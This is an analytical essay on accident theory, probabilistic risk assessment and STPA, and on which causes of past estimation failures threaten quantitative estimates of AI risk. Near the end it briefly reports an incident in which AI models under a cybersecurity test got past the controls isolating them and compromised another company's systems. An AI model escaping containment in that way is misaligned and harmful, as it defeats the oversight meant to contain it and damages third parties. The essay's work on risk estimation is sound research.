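Perrow sorts systems by two properties. In a linear system, parts affect each other in an expected and visible order. In a complex one, parts share equipment, feed back on each other or sit close together, so a fault can spread by a route nobody planned. Coupling is tight when the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order and lost parts have few substitutes. It is loose when there is slack. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry, gives examples of each combination:

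| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Dams | Assembly lines |
| Complex | Nuclear and chemical plants | Universities |

A few small failures in a complex, tightly coupled system can interact in a way that defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators, and the damage spreads before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow calls this a normal accident, or system accident. By "normal" he means that the system's design makes such an accident inevitable, though it may be rare. His model case was Three Mile Island, where he counts four failures. Three had happened before, and he thinks the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone.

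Knowing how often each failure occurs doesn't reveal what several of them do together, which is a problem for PRA. A plant with 100 kinds of small failure has about 3.9 million combinations of four. A computer can list them, but somebody has to work out what each would do to the plant.

Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes an earlier warning of this interaction. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, an electricity producer, had written a report explaining how a leak could lead operators to cut back the emergency injection. The NRC received it 16 months before the accident, and the reactor's manufacturer received it 11 months before. Perrow thinks such warnings stand out only in hindsight, since plants sent the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year. That helps explain why busy staff overlooked the report, but it doesn't make the accident unforeseeable to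 risk analysts, whose job includes looking for such interactions.

The claim that accidents are inevitable is also hard to compare with a PRA, because it includes no frequency. Even a plant with a true rate of one accident in a million years will have one if it runs long enough.

Perrow made one numerical forecast. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American plants and expected about sixteen more in the next five years (400 reactor-years). Whether he was right depends on what counts as a near accident. The NRC's precursor study found 52 significant events between 1969 and 1979, more than three times his count.

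The later record limits how dangerous such events can have been. American reactors had no core-damage accidents in the 3,440 reactor-years after 1980. If such events had continued at Perrow's rate of one per 25 reactor-years and one in ten had damaged a core, there would have been about 14 core-damage accidents. If only one in 100 had damaged a core, the chance of having no such accidents would have been 25%.

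### Which accidents fit the theory?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Hopkins (1999) objects that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts badly and offers little help with policy. Perrow partly concedes the first point. He writes that ordinary component failures cause far more accidents than the kind the theory describes, and he excludes Challenger, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, from the theory because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all four.

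Yet MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), an admiring review of Perrow's book, held that these same disasters bore out his warnings "perfectly". If a sympathetic reviewer and the theory's author classify such famous cases differently, analysts are unlikely to agree on obscure ones. By Perrow's classification, the theory also doesn't explain why NASA underestimated the risk of an accident like Challenger. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), Hopkins questioned whether even the theory's original example fits.

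Researchers have rarely tested the theory. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 American oil refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between their reliability and the resources available to them. Wolf treats resources as a factor in coupling, so this is some evidence that slack matters. But refineries with more resources may also have better maintenance and training, so someone who blamed accidents on poor management would expect the same result.

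### Complex organisations with good records

Another group of researchers, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters. Their examples include American air traffic control, two aircraft carriers and the managers of electricity grids. They attribute these safety records to shared safety goals, learning from mistakes, extensive backups, and a culture that combines central control with local freedom to act.

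Perrow doubts that an organisation can fully combine central and local control. Tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time to consult, while complex systems need local control because only the people on the spot can make sense of an unexpected failure.

Roberts counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply that almost any surviving organisation would meet this definition. An airline with 500 flights a day has 10,000 chances to crash every 20 days, so it could lose an aircraft every year and still meet it. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity, and they note that landing on aircraft carriers has a relatively high accident rate.

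They also argue that these organisations don't test Perrow's theory, because their systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled in his sense. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, which gives them time to correct a mistake. La Porte and Consolini themselves describe staff with nearly full technical knowledge of their work. This reply is reasonable, but if Perrow's supporters reclassify every safe system as loosely coupled, no safety record can count against the theory. To avoid this, they would need to classify systems before looking at their accidents.

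The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who is not a neutral source, Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Rivalry between groups made training ineffective and often kept the organisations from learning from accidents. But none of these events led to an accidental nuclear explosion, so a high-reliability researcher could count many of them as successes.

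Sagan also argued that backups may do more harm than good. Leveson gives the example of a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the extra system that managed the two versions.

Leveson shares Perrow's concern about complexity but not his pessimism. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow considers only one remedy, adding backups, which makes systems more complex, when engineers could instead remove a hazardous material or separate the parts. Engineers can also protect people from accidents they didn't foresee, since lifeboats help whatever sinks the ship. The criticism that Perrow considers only backups is slightly unfair, because in his encyclopedia entry he also recommends making dangerous systems simpler and more loosely coupled, though he would abandon some of them altogether.

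### When every part works

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

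The computer had done what its specification required. More reliable parts would not have helped, because the danger came from the specification. Leveson therefore separates reliability, meaning that a part meets its specification, from safety, meaning that the system has no accidents.

Her alternative is the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller may be a computer, an operator, a manager or a regulator. It receives feedback and gives commands based on its model of the system's current state. Accidents happen when nothing enforces a necessary constraint, such as matching the cooling to the reaction. Often this is because the controller's model is wrong.

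### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander as it arrived at Mars in December 1999. A parachute and then engines were supposed to slow its descent. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, when the computer was supposed to shut off the engines. Tests showed that a sensor could also give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the ground. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the software accepted any signal that lasted two consecutive readings.

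*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that engineers had programmed the computer to start reading the sensors early to even out its workload. At a height of 40 metres, the computer would have acted on the false signal and shut off the engines. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's puts the impact speed at 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

Investigators found this explanation compelling but had no flight data to confirm it. The flaw was serious even if something else destroyed the lander first. One official told the space reporter Harwood that "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us".

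Suppose an analyst had drawn a fault tree for the engines stopping too early, with one box for each sensor breaking. If each sensor had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking in a way that signalled touchdown, the three would add about 3 in 1,000 to the estimated probability of the accident. But a working sensor could cause the same accident. If the boxes had covered any touchdown signal received before landing, the analyst would have had to consider what the sensors normally do, and the estimated probability might have been close to 1.

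Leveson holds that no component failed, but the record is less clear. Dr. Dobb's reports that engineers knew about the false signals and required the software to ignore them, but that the requirement didn't describe them specifically. If so, the software violated a requirement, though a vague one. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that engineers didn't repeat the full leg test after correcting the wiring.

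Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes a case in which a PRA missed an interaction. An Air Force system had two relief valves, and an operator had to open the second if the first stayed shut. The light for the first valve showed only that the valve had power, as a similar light did at Three Mile Island. The first valve stayed shut but its light came on, so the operator didn't open the second, and the system exploded. An extensive PRA had correctly assigned a low probability to both valves failing. If each valve failed independently one time in a hundred, both would fail one time in 10,000. But with the misleading light, the first valve failing was enough to cause the accident, so the risk would be one in a hundred.

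PRA analysts can reply that a tree could include this link, because its probabilities can depend on earlier events. Leveson's criticism allows for this, since she calls fault trees inadequate "if they focus on component failure". But to include the link, the analysts still had to know how the light was wired.

### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method based on STAMP for finding such problems before an accident. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps.

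First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as the destruction of the spacecraft. They then list the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the lander, one hazard would be falling too fast near the ground. Finally, they reverse each hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the lander must not fall too fast near the ground.

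Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives each command and receives feedback. The lander's computer commands the engines and receives feedback from the leg sensors. A fuller diagram would include the engineers who write the software and the managers who approve the tests.

In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. The handbook uses a computer that applies an aircraft's brakes:

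| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| A needed command is missing | The computer doesn't brake after landing |
| A command causes a hazard | It brakes during a normal take-off |
| The timing or order is wrong | It brakes too long after touchdown |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | It releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed enough |

Finally, they look for causal scenarios that explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the lander as an example. The unsafe command is to shut off the engines while the lander is still in the air. The computer gives this command because vibration in the unfolding legs sets off a sensor, and the computer wrongly registers that the lander is on the ground. Thomas already knew the cause, so the example illustrates the method but does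 not test it.

STPA has a clear advantage for errors of commission. At the two-pump plant, its third step would prompt analysts to consider operators stopping the pumps while the reactor still needs cooling, a possibility the original event tree left out. Analysts using ATHEANA also look for situations in which a harmful action would seem right, but with STPA they ask the same questions about computers and managers as about operators.

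Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe command are provably complete, but this doesn't guarantee that the list of circumstances is complete. Somebody still has to think of the unfolding legs, or of the flood that stops both pumps from responding to a command.

### Does STPA find more than a fault tree?

Leveson and Thomas write that many studies have compared STPA with fault trees, event trees and failure-mode analysis, which lists the ways each part could fail. They say STPA always found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed the method and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on it. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, a paper on MIT's website for the method, says only that scientific comparisons with traditional tools "are beginning".

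A 2014 study compared STPA with fault tree analysis on an uncrewed spacecraft of JAXA, the Japanese space agency. According to Kim's slides, published by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, STPA found everything the fault tree analysis had identified, plus scenarios involving design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. Leveson and Thomas co-wrote the study, so it wasn't independent of the method's developers.

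A longer list of scenarios is also weak evidence of a better method, because the additional scenarios may be unimportant or impossible. Analysts who already know the results of a fault tree can build on them. When only one team uses each method, the teams' skill may explain the difference, as in the Halden study.

Ordinary fault trees and event trees can represent some of the handbook's examples. On the Boeing 787, valves had to open to help clear smoke after a battery malfunction, but the malfunction also cut off their power. In WASH-1400's teaching example, the loss of electric power likewise disabled the other safeguards.

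Blind tests would be the most persuasive evidence. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons the analysts did not know the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. The length of the list alone would not easily explain such a result, especially if outsiders had chosen the cases.

### Choosing between repairs

STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method, in which analysts list an unsafe command even if a safeguard would probably correct it. The analysts can rank the results by the severity of the loss, but not by how often it would happen.

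This makes it hard to decide what to repair first. The National Academies recommend explicit, quantitative measures of risk so that managers can compare ways of reducing it. Suppose the two-pump plant's owner can afford only one of two repairs: a wall against a flood that would cause an accident once in 10,000 years, or a third pump that would remove most of the original one-in-a-million risk. Both scenarios end in the same loss, so STPA gives the owner no reason to prefer the wall, but under a PRA the wall would be the better choice even if the flood estimate were ten times too high.

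Leveson answers that engineers who know enough about a design flaw to measure it would do better to fix it. This is good advice when the repair is cheap, such as rewiring a light, but less useful when it is expensive, such as building a seawall, and the money could be spent elsewhere.

Leveson and Thomas also object that probabilities suit parts that fail at random, and that software and people don't fail this way. But even if a program responds the same way every time, a probability can describe how often the circumstances that trigger the response arise. For the gearbox alarm at the chemical reactor, an analyst could estimate how often low oil would coincide with a fresh dose of catalyst. Analysts could therefore use STPA to find accident scenarios, then remove the ones that are cheap to fix and add the rest to a PRA.

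### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Researchers could test whether STPA finds more real causes than fault trees by giving separate teams the designs of systems that later had accidents, without telling them what happened. If teams found the cause half the time with fault trees and 80% of the time with STPA, about 40 analyses with each method would probably be enough to show the difference. The researchers would also have to count false alarms and hours of work.

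Researchers could test Perrow's theory by scoring plants for complexity and coupling in advance, then comparing accident rates at plants with similar budgets and management. Testing the high-reliability researchers' claims would require a similar comparison between organisations that do the same job, including those with poor records.

Other disagreements are about definitions. More data cannot settle whether software that follows a bad specification has "failed", or refute a claim that accidents are inevitable if the claim gives no accident rate. Data alone also cannot settle how much risk people should accept in return for electricity or space travel. Dulac and colleagues recall that Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions "trans-scientific" because they also involve ethics and politics.

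## Which causes explain most of the misses?

Accident reports seldom refer back to the original risk assessment (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014, *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*), so nobody can count the causes of misses directly. The closest substitute is a NASA-funded study that estimates how much risk a PRA leaves out when a system is new.

### Unknown and underappreciated risks

Benjamin and colleagues call a risk unknown if nobody has thought of the scenario, and underappreciated if people know of it but think it much less likely than it is. They classify both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated risks, because engineers already knew that cold could make O-rings fail and that foam could damage the orbiter.

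The risk that a PRA would have missed was measured by lowering two inputs in NASA's retrospective Shuttle PRA, the chances of a booster failure and of debris damage, as if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had not happened. The full risk was about five times the reduced figure just before Challenger's last flight, and about three times before the 87th flight. If the full risk before Challenger was about 1 in 10 per flight, the estimate from a detailed PRA would have been about 1 in 50, which still implies a 40% chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights.

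The factor of five is hypothetical, because NASA had no detailed PRA at the time. Existing studies gave figures from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers claimed 1 in 100,000, so the real shortfall was between 3.5-fold and 10,000-fold. The two lowered inputs also came from the latest version of the model, which describes a Shuttle with a redesigned booster and better protection against foam, so the ratio partly measures how well the repairs worked. An analyst in 1986 might have chosen quite different values.

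### Early rocket failures

Benjamin and colleagues also examined 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times by the end of 1999, and 28% of those systems' first five launches failed (21 of 75). The failure rate over all 3,665 launches of the 19 systems was about 7%.

Rockets become more reliable over time, but this doesn't show that analysts underestimated the early risk, because most of these programmes never had a PRA to compare with the record. Benjamin and colleagues had to infer what a PRA would have found. In the early flights, the failure rate halved about every 40 launches, which they attribute to engineers discovering and removing unknown or underappreciated faults. They treat the slower decline that followed as known risk and extend it back to the first flight. For the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, the curve for the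 fast decline starts at a failure rate of 72%, about 10 times the 7.3% at which the curve for the slower decline starts.

But engineers under pressure to launch may have known about many of the early faults and flown anyway. In that case, the ratio reflects faults they knew about as well as ones they didn't. The early rates are also uncertain. Benjamin and colleagues based them on runs of ten failures and acknowledge that other researchers got significantly different rates from the same launches.

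### A margin for missing risk

NASA projects routinely keep reserves for cost, schedule and weight, but not for calculated risk. Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin, stated as a multiple of the calculated risk:

| Type of system | Example | Full early risk ÷ known risk | Proposed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, with the risk no longer falling | Mature rockets | – | 0 |
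| Proven technology, little time pressure, safety put first | Delta | 1 | About 1 |
| Moderate time pressure, cost or schedule as important as safety | Atlas | 3 | About 2 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule as important as safety | Shuttle | 5 | About 4 |
| New technology, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule | Soyuz and Molniya | 10 | Up to 9 |

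With a margin of 4, the full risk is five times the calculated risk. If NASA accepted at most a 1 in 500 chance of losing a crew, the risk calculated in the PRA for such a vehicle would have to be 1 in 2,500 or lower. The margins apply only to full PRAs whose known risks agree with experience of similar systems. A study that deliberately leaves out a major hazard would need a larger margin.

The margin should equal the ratio minus one, so Delta's should be zero. Benjamin and colleagues also give a margin of 2 to new technology developed under pressure by an organisation that puts safety first. None of their rockets fits that description, so they imagined a safer Shuttle. In 2014, they described it as a Shuttle whose managers had made safety their top priority. In a later version of the study, it was one with the post-Columbia improvements from the start.

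Their list of causes comes mainly from earlier writing on accidents:

- complicated links between subsystems
- designs scaled beyond what engineers have experience with
- new technology
- priorities other than safety
- hierarchical management
- responsibility divided between suppliers without enough oversight
- pressure to meet schedules and budgets

Four ratios are too few to show which of these seven conditions matter most. The conditions also tend to occur together, and the researchers knew each rocket's record when they described how its builders had worked. The study still supports multiplying a new system's calculated risk by roughly two to ten.

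### What reviewers find wrong

Rae and colleagues searched for evidence that quantitative risk assessment, the wider family of methods that includes PRA, gives accurate totals. They concluded that it does not. In European exercises like the one on the ammonia store, teams' estimates had been up to a million times apart. Rae and colleagues then listed the flaws that can occur in an assessment and checked the list against nine published peer reviews, including those of WASH-1400 and NASA's Shuttle assessments. These are some of the flaws, with the number of reviews that reported each:

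| Flaw | Reviews, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Ignores the possibility that its methods or models are unreliable | 6 |
| Doesn't recommend checking its conclusions against experience where needed | 6 |
| Leaves out organisational failures | 4 |
| Uses unrealistic or inappropriate data | 4 |
| Leaves out human contributions to accidents | 3 |
| Leaves out external events such as natural disasters | 2 |
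| Gives results that look contrived, such as exactly meeting a target | 2 |
| Has no means of staying up to date | 2 |
| Mishandles links between failures | 1 |

The table shows what reviewers noticed, which may differ from what causes accidents. Most of the nine assessments covered subjects such as gluten in food and radon in drinking water, rather than reactors or spacecraft.

The bottom row also conflicts with the researchers' own experience. Rae and colleagues call mishandled links between events the most common flaw they have seen in probability calculations. One assessment put the chance of a mechanical containment system failing at 1 in 10⁷² because it assumed that twelve bolts would fail independently. A one-in-a-million chance of failure for each bolt would give that figure. Yet they rank this flaw as less serious than omitted hazards, among those unlikely to dominate the result,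 although it clearly did so in the bolt example.

Some of the studies they cite compare assessments with later events. Crawford found few cases where this comparison was possible, but in those cases the accidents came from causes that the analysts had not quantified. Suokas and Pyy compared hazard lists for several chemical plants with the plants' later accidents and incidents. The lists had significant gaps, and covered physical failures best and management and design problems worst. Both findings suggest that omissions are a cause of the misses.

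Later work also suggests that many assessments are incomplete. *Risk validation by the regulator in Seveso companies* reports that regulators reviewing European sites that handle dangerous chemicals found known dangers that companies had ignored, weak evidence for probabilities, and little proof that the hazard lists were complete. *Reducing unknown risk* argues that scenarios missing from assessments are a significant reason major accidents in the Netherlands and Belgium have stopped becoming rarer.

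Evidence on whether assessments are accurate remains limited. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, note that researchers have studied the question much less than the wide use of the methods would suggest. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* examined 151 articles published between 2010 and 2019 and found no relationship between the industry an article covered and whether its authors considered validation.

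### Six cases and eight causes

The table below uses this rule:

- A cause is necessary (N) if the estimate would still have missed the accident after analysts had corrected every other fault.
- It is contributing (C) if it helped produce a fault or kept people from correcting one, but a fair estimate was possible without removing it.
- It is absent (–) if there is no good evidence that it affected the estimate.

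A fault that fits two causes counts under both. The marks show only errors in the estimate, so a factor that was important to an accident may have no mark.

| Cause | Browns Ferry | Three Mile Island | Challenger | Columbia | Fukushima | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted scenario | N | N | – | N | N | – |
| Shared failures | N | C | C | – | N | – |
| Operator actions | C | N | – | – | – | N |
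| Management | – | C | C | C | C | C |
| Drift | – | – | C | C | – | – |
| Inputs and judgments | – | – | N | C | N | N |
| Institutional pressure | – | – | C | – | C | C |
| Form of the model | – | C | – | – | C | – |

The estimates are WASH-1400 for the first two cases, the NASA-sponsored booster studies for Challenger, the tile study and the Shuttle PRAs of the 1990s for Columbia, TEPCO's plant studies for Fukushima, and Boeing's certification assessment for the 737 MAX. Browns Ferry was not strictly a miss, because the core survived and the final version of WASH-1400 came out seven months after the fire. Its marks show which faults would have produced a miss.

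Some marks are debatable. Columbia gets an N for omission because the tile study did not cover the wing panel that broke, although it had identified falling foam as a danger. The institutional pressure marks for TEPCO and Boeing reflect how the companies handled unwelcome results, because their motives are uncertain.

### Why the causes overlap

Omitted scenarios and bad inputs were each a necessary cause of three of the five actual misses, operator actions of two, and shared failures of one. But a miss is by definition an estimate that left out the scenario or gave it too low a frequency, so nearly every miss will fit one of the first two categories, whatever its underlying cause.

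The ranking also depends on how faults that fit two categories are counted. The omitted scenario at Three Mile Island was an operator action, and the bad input in the 737 MAX assessment was the pilots' reaction time. If both faults count only as operator actions, then omissions, bad inputs and operator actions are each necessary in two misses.

Some estimates had several faults, and all of them had to be corrected to avoid a miss. If TEPCO had added tsunamis to its studies but kept its maximum height of 5.7 metres, the water in its model would never have reached the reactor buildings. If it had also corrected the height but assumed that the generators failed independently, the estimate would still have been far too low. The miss can't be attributed to just one of these faults, because any of the three alone was enough to cause it.

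### Investigators and their theories

Researchers tend to find the kind of cause they study. For Three Mile Island, some investigators blamed the operators, the Kemeny Commission examined what had confused them, and Perrow blamed the interaction of small failures. Benjamin and colleagues mainly blame poor diagnostic equipment in the control room. They also say that Fukushima was a known risk and may just have been bad luck, although TEPCO's studies left tsunamis out.

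Reviewers of the same document can disagree just as much. In the peer review of the gluten study, one of those Rae and colleagues analysed, one reviewer found mostly failures to document the work, while another found mostly questions on which competent experts could differ. The marks in the table of cases have the same weakness. A fairer test would have several people mark the cases without seeing each other's answers.

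Even if every cause were marked correctly, these five misses would be weak evidence about misses in general. If they were a random sample, a cause found in three of them could be present in anywhere from 15% to 95% of all misses, and a cause found in one could be present in 0.5% to 72%. But they are not a random sample, since all five are famous disasters and two happened to the same vehicle.

### The two-pump plant

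It might seem possible to rank the causes by how much each one changed the accident frequency at the hypothetical two-pump plant:

| Changed assumption | Effect on the accident frequency |
|---|---|
| A forgotten flood once in 10,000 years | 100 times as high |
| Operators wrongly stop both pumps in 1 of 1,000 disturbances | 100 times |
| One plant in ten is badly run | 17 times |
| Mechanics test the pumps every four months instead of monthly | 16 times |
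| A tenth of pump failures have a shared cause | 11 times |
| Both pumps have the same, very uncertain failure rate | 7 times |
| An expert's range for the accident frequency is too narrow | 3 times |

These figures are based on invented numbers, so they illustrate how each cause works but don't measure its actual effect. Different numbers would change the order of the causes. For example, a flood once in 100,000 years would multiply the frequency by 11 instead of 100. Institutional pressure and the form of the model have no rows because they act through the other causes, such as when a sponsor chooses a failure rate or a tree has no branch for a wrong action.

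### What ranking the cases support

The clearest result is that poor failure statistics for ordinary parts, such as pumps, valves and sensors, rank last among the causes. Better statistics for these parts would not have been enough to make the estimate fair in any of the six cases. The bad inputs were a booster failure rate that NASA set far below the historical record, a maximum tsunami height, and an assumption about pilots. This agrees with Crawford's finding, and with the NRC's finding that PRA failure rates for components broadly matched operating experience.

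The cases do not support a firm ranking of omitted scenarios, bad judgments and operator actions. Shared failures were necessary in only one of the five misses, but this is weak evidence that they matter less, because there are so few cases.

Management, drift and institutional pressure were never judged necessary, but the rule for judging necessity makes that result almost inevitable. These causes affect an estimate by changing what analysts include or assume, so correcting the analysts' errors would repair the estimate even if the organisation stayed the same. Management would rank first as an explanation of why those errors went uncorrected, because it contributed to all five misses.

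## Which of these causes most threaten estimates of AI risk?

Omitted scenarios threaten estimates of AI risk most, followed by expert judgments that nobody can yet check against outcomes. Reactor analysts had both problems, but they could count pump failures and study near misses. Analysts of AI catastrophe have far fewer such records, and developers replace the systems under study every few months.

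### How people estimate AI risk

The approach closest to an ordinary PRA models one scenario at a time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario with three quantities: how often somebody starts it, the chance that every step succeeds, and the harm that follows. It estimates these for a world without useful AI, and experts then estimate how each would change if an AI system could solve certain test problems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

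Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to cover more ground. Their assessors work through what a system can do, what it knows and what it can access, and trace how each could lead to harm. Because AI has little failure history, the assessors choose bands about an order of magnitude wide. Murray and colleagues quote the formula they suggest for likelihood:

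P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an assessor knows each of the three factors only to within a tenfold band, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

Other researchers want numbers for deciding when a risk has become intolerable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI companies' published thresholds and found that they generally lack probabilities. Most describe a capability, often with a vague word such as "meaningful" or "significant". One exception is Magic, whose threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. The paper proposes combining test results, incident data and expert opinion in Bayesian networks, the diagrams of linked probabilities that some analysts use for organisational factors.

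AI developers mostly assess risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic, which publishes risk reports, summed up the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Developers can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Some researchers have tried to put probabilities on the claims in a safety case, but confidence in the conclusion falls quickly as claims are added. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% certain, the conclusion is only about 60% certain.

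Individuals also estimate the chance of human extinction without modelling any scenario in detail. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions, gave a median of 0.38%.

Regulators now require AI risk assessments without specifying how to make them. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

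### From a test score to a ransomware bill

One of the nine cyber models covers ransomware attacks on small companies. Criminals break in, copy the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand money. Murray and colleagues estimated from industry reports that ten groups of about ten people each make 200 attacks a year, and that an attack succeeds only if it gets through nine steps.

They measured AI capability with two sets of problems. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real security flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The estimators learned which problem was the hardest an AI could solve, then judged how much such an AI would help with each step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an earlier pilot, in which an expert raises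 the chance of successfully creating malware by 5% after hearing that an AI can solve a puzzle called Unbreakable.

The best systems tested by October 2025 solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. For an AI at that level, the most likely values were:

| Step | Without AI | With the best AI of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a public-facing program | 60% | 66% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% |
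| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypt the data and block recovery | 80% | 82% |
| Four other steps, all succeeding | 59% | 59% |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | 10.4% |

The last four steps stay the same because Murray and colleagues did not ask for new estimates where the chance of success was already at least 85%.

A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million without AI, of which $650,000 is for recovery. The rest is the average ransom, since about 30% of victims pay roughly $550,000. The yearly harm is then

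10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

With AI, the most likely values rise to 12 groups, 215 attacks per group and about $0.915 million in harm per successful attack. The estimated total harm is then about $245 million, 2.4 times the estimate without AI.

Multiplying the most likely values gives only a rough estimate, because the uncertainties are large and lopsided. When Murray and colleagues simulated the whole range of estimates, the harm with 2025's AI had a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, and the most likely value was $103 million. The $102 million figure for harm without AI came from simple multiplication, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that AI adds no harm.

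The figures without AI can be checked roughly against records. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the modelled groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. Nobody has a similar count for the figures with AI, in the right-hand column of the table.

### Scenarios outside the model

A fault tree or Bayesian network can include a "leak" term, the probability that the outcome occurs by a route the analysts did not model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. They also chose scenarios partly because similar attacks had been common in the past, and note that this biases the set against new kinds of attack.

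Participants at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current methods may therefore give only lower bounds on the total risk. A sum over a few scenarios is a lower bound only if the risk from the missing scenarios exceeds any overestimate in the modelled ones. The ransomware model, for example, could overestimate the risk because it assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond to it. If developers' safeguards stopped half of the criminals from getting any help, the extra harm from AI would fall.

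Estimates of AI risk are more likely to leave out ways an accident could happen than estimates for reactors were. A reactor has one purpose and a limited set of ways to overheat, whereas people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model. An AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, can also do harm that nobody asked for. The wrong actions it could take are practically endless, as they were for the operators at Three Mile Island.

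In all nine cyber risk models, the attackers are human. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes an incident in which its own AI models, during a cybersecurity test, got past the controls isolating them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. A study of criminal misuse could reasonably exclude such incidents, but anyone who used its total as an estimate of all cyber risk from AI would be leaving them out.

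Murray and colleagues expected entirely new kinds of attack to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That may have been true of total damage, since ordinary cybercrime is so common. The assumption is much weaker for catastrophes, where a single new scenario could contribute most of the risk.

The usual remedy is to add scenarios learned from experience. AI developers can do this too, but incident records often lack the necessary detail. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. The systematic search proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues may find scenarios earlier. As with STPA, the best evidence for this would be a blind test against later incidents.

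### Do the parts fail independently?

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, although this is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. Modelling the link between every pair of inputs takes a lot of work, since five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45.

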